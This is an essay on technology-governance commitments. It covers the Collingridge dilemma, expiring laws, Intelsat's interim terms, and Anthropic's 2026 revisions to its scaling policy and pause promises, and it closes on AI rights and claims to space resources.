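### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it is so hard to control a technology at the right time. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and daily habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British inquiry into motor cars, in which the main concern was the dust they raised from unsurfaced roads.

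The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove useless or harmful, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprotected.

Anthropic ran into this problem when assessing whether its models could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explained in the post announcing its revised policy that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial that the company supported gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. A government that waited for conclusive evidence about the latest model might therefore never act.

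Collingridge recommended choosing policies that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they turn out to be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new rule has a 60 percent chance of doing good worth 10 a year for 20 years, and a 40 percent chance of doing the same amount of harm. If the rule is permanent, its expected value is 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 200 = 40. If it expires after five years and legislators renew it only if it works, a bad rule does 50 of harm instead of 200, and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 50 = 100.

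That assumes legislators judge the rule correctly. The expected value would fall back to 40 if they renewed every rule without looking at the results, or if they dropped all the bad rules but let two-thirds of the good ones lapse.

### Expiry dates

MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions end after a set period, such as 20 years, unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson went further in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. He took the number from mortality tables, which indicated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead about 19 years later.

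Jefferson expected the reply that each generation can repeal the laws it dislikes, and he answered that repeal is too difficult because factions and corrupt legislators can block it. A law with an expiry date ends unless its supporters win a vote to renew it. Madison objected that regular expiry would weaken respect for government and make property insecure. He added that some public debts pay for improvements that benefit later generations, who can fairly help repay them. The United States never adopted Jefferson's rule.

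Congress has put expiry dates on individual laws, with mixed results. It let a ten-year ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapse in 2004, but it repeatedly renewed the temporary surveillance powers it had introduced after the attacks of September 2001. An expiry date gives legislators an occasion to reconsider a law but doesn't ensure that they do so carefully. They would be more likely to examine a law properly if they had to publish an independent evaluation before voting on it.

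Nineteen years is also a very long time in AI. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. For example, a law might last until the world had done 100 times as much AI computation as it did in the law's first year. If the yearly amount stayed constant, the law would last a century. If it doubled every year, the law would expire in its seventh year, and if it quadrupled every year, just after its fourth. Legislators would then have to reconsider the law sooner if AI advanced quickly, but officials would need a reliable way to measure AI computation worldwide.

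### What Intelsat's interim terms achieved

The founding members of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, signed interim agreements in 1964. Comsat, an American company, held 61 percent of the organisation and managed the network, so the terms strongly favoured the United States. MacAskill reports that other countries were more willing to join because the terms were temporary.

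Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and had nearly worldwide coverage by 1969, when members began to negotiate the definitive agreements that took effect in 1973. These limited each member to 40 percent of the votes and provided for an international staff to take over management from Comsat. The interim terms therefore let members build the network quickly and gave weaker members a real chance to improve their position later. They also stayed in force until the new terms replaced them, so four years of negotiation didn't interrupt service.

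Governments could set up a joint AI project in the same way, but the weaker members would take a bigger risk. The United States still needed other countries in 1969, because a telephone call by satellite needs a station at each end. A country that led a successful AI project might not need its partners after five years, and they would then have nothing to bargain with.

MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry. New chip factories take a long time to build, so these countries would have considerable influence early on. They should use it to settle the permanent terms while the leader still depends on their supplies.

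### If-then commitments

Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if its model reaches a certain level of ability, it will add certain safeguards or stop. This lets the developer hold off on strict safeguards until they are needed. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic built its 2023 policy on this idea and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

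The weak point is deciding whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Williams and Freund add that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would force it to pause or pay for expensive safeguards.

A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic once promised that when a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic would make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In February 2026 it dropped that threshold and kept a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic no longer promises to make the detailed case at either threshold, though it recommends that the industry make a strong argument for safety at the higher one.

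An outside body, rather than the developer, could judge whether a threshold has been crossed. The developer could also agree to treat a threshold as crossed whenever the evidence is unclear. Anthropic has done this in some cases, adding safeguards while still unsure that a model needed them. A legislature could avoid some of the ambiguity by listing specific abilities, as the Sanders-Casar bill does, but the list may soon be out of date.

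### Staged release and outside review

After a small first release, a company can withdraw a model more easily if its customers can readily replace it. In Tewari's model of firms adopting AI, a firm that can easily replace one AI model with another loses less by adopting early. A hospital that builds its software to make such replacements easy can also switch to a safer model without redesigning the whole system.

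Authorities can reverse restrictions as well as releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, the US government ordered the company to restrict the model because officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around its safeguards (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*). Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave users no more harmful help than other public models did. By 30 June, the company had announced that the model would return (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*).

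A mistaken restriction that lasts less than three weeks does little damage. But the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, and Anthropic asked for a shared framework. A permanent review body could provide one. It should be able to loosen restrictions as well as tighten them, because otherwise its early mistakes would accumulate.

The body also needs authority that doesn't come from the company it reviews. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, and the company asks them to publish their comments on its risk reports within 30 days. But Anthropic has to obtain such a review only if a model is extremely capable and the company has removed so much from the public report that readers can't judge the risk themselves. The reviewers can't stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive and its safety officer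 propose changes to the policy, and the company's board approves them after consulting a separate trust.

This makes the policy easy to correct but hard for outsiders to rely on. Anthropic lists three more revisions in the three months after February.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). It later described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards.

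The promise always had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened the exception to include cases where a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but it promised to press the US government to regulate.

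On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause. The table shows what Anthropic promises in version 3.0 if it can't make a strong case that the risk is contained.

| Situation | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All leading competitors have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches their safeguards |
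| A less careful competitor is level or close behind | Pause, unless Anthropic used the exception | No promise to pause |

The two promises to delay apply only to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also moved its more demanding measures, such as protection against theft by the most capable governments, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

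Anthropic's main reason was that total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if it paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also thought that one company could not achieve some of the safeguards it might need later. RAND, for example, has concluded that nobody can yet reliably protect a model's weights against the most capable governments. Ambiguous test results and a political climate hostile to regulation had also made it hard to persuade others to act. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member preferred responding more flexibly over being bound in advance.

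The argument about rivals is strong, but the old exception already covered a less careful competitor taking the lead. Removing the promise therefore gave Anthropic little new freedom, although it made the policy a more accurate statement of what the company would do.

Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause under the old policy, and they prefer an open admission to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Their strongest objection is that the public has lost a warning signal. If Anthropic had stopped work and given up revenue because its own model was too dangerous, governments would probably have noticed. They are much less likely to notice a report in which the company calls the risk high and explains why it is going ahead.

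Other critics think the damage extends beyond Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers consider the change a broken commitment, and that some now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments again. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported a wider retreat, though competition and politics could have caused it without Anthropic's example.

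The Center for AI Safety returned to the subject on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, by organising *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about its dangers, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It also says the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center specifically cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week.

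Anthropic did weaken its promises about future models, but it is unfair to say it did so quietly, because it published the new policy with a long explanation. The signatories also include people who want AI built as fast as possible, so the statement is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for a binding pause.

Twelve days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can evidently pause without having promised to. But Anthropic can end this pause whenever it chooses, so competitors can't count on it lasting. Amodei hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time.

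### When a promise should be hard to break

A firm promise can change what rivals do. In the earlier example of two countries with a shared cost of 30, each should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 53 percent likely to do so. A promise that makes a rival 60 percent confident is therefore enough, but one that leaves it at 50 percent is not. A time-consistent speed limit, which a regulator acting for society has no reason to abandon, needs much less enforcement than a promise to give up a large profit.

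Companies also need protection from their own future incentives. By the time a test shows that a nearly finished model is dangerous, the company has already paid to develop it and customers are waiting, so it is a bad time to start discussing whether safety is worth a delay. Anthropic wanted its original policy to settle such questions in advance.

The board member's image of the mast suggests how to make a commitment that is binding but not permanent. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens, whose song lures men to their deaths. He orders them to ignore him if he begs to be freed, but they untie him once the danger is over. A company could similarly give an outside body the power to block its releases for three years, with no right to take that power back early.

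Basic rights need the longest protection, because an expiry date gives their opponents a regular chance to abolish them by blocking renewal. The US Constitution's ban on racial discrimination in voting has no expiry date, but Congress put expiry dates on important parts of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which enforces the ban. One of these parts required certain states and counties to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Congress renewed the temporary parts four times, and each time it could revise the methods of enforcement without putting the right itself to a vote.

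### Choosing the kind of commitment

Whether a commitment should be binding, conditional or temporary depends on which mistake would be worse and on what people can expect to learn. It should be binding if dropping it could cause permanent harm and keeping it unnecessarily would do little harm. If people can agree now on an observable fact that should change the commitment, they can make it conditional on that fact. If they expect to learn more but can't say what would change their minds, they should give it an expiry date and decide in advance what happens if nobody renews it.

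| Kind of commitment | Rights for AI systems | Space resources |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | A ban on cruelty to systems that may be conscious | No claims beyond the solar system without international agreement |
| Conditional | Little yet, because nobody has an agreed test for consciousness | Stricter limits once the space economy reaches a set size |
| Expiring | Rules on whether AI systems can own property or earn pay | Licences for small-scale mining |

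A ban on cruelty to AI systems passes the test for a binding commitment. People would lose only some convenience and perhaps some useful experiments if the systems feel nothing, but if the systems are conscious and the ban lapses, a vast number of them could suffer before anyone restored it.

Putting an expiry date on AI systems' right to vote wouldn't make it easier to take back, because AI systems could renew it if they were a majority of voters. A government that withholds the vote from them for now should set a date to reconsider.

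Property and pay for AI systems are harder to decide. MacAskill thinks AI rights should probably be temporary at first, because we don't yet know enough to choose well. He also thinks rights could make AI systems less inclined to seize power. These ideas are in tension, because a system that expects to lose its property in ten years has less reason to cooperate than one that can count on keeping it. A government could reduce the problem by promising that systems will keep whatever they earn under the temporary rules. But that promise would be hard to reverse, so it would be wise to limit how much they can earn at first.

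In space, the main danger is that a temporary advantage becomes permanent. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever captured much of it first could outgrow everyone else without fighting a war. If a temporary ban on large claims expired, a race would start that day. It would be safer to follow Intelsat's example and keep the ban in force until governments agree on something better. Those who benefit from the ban could then delay a settlement, but an unnecessary delay does much less lasting damage than a permanent claim.

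MacAskill suggests that restrictions could take effect once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. This threshold is easier to measure than most thresholds for AI, but it may come too late. If Earth's economy stayed the same size and the space economy doubled every year, the space economy would grow from 1 percent of Earth's to the same size in less than seven years, or in a little over three if it doubled every six months. Intelsat's members took nine years to move from interim to definitive terms, so governments would need to agree on the restrictions well before the threshold is reached and bring them into force only then.
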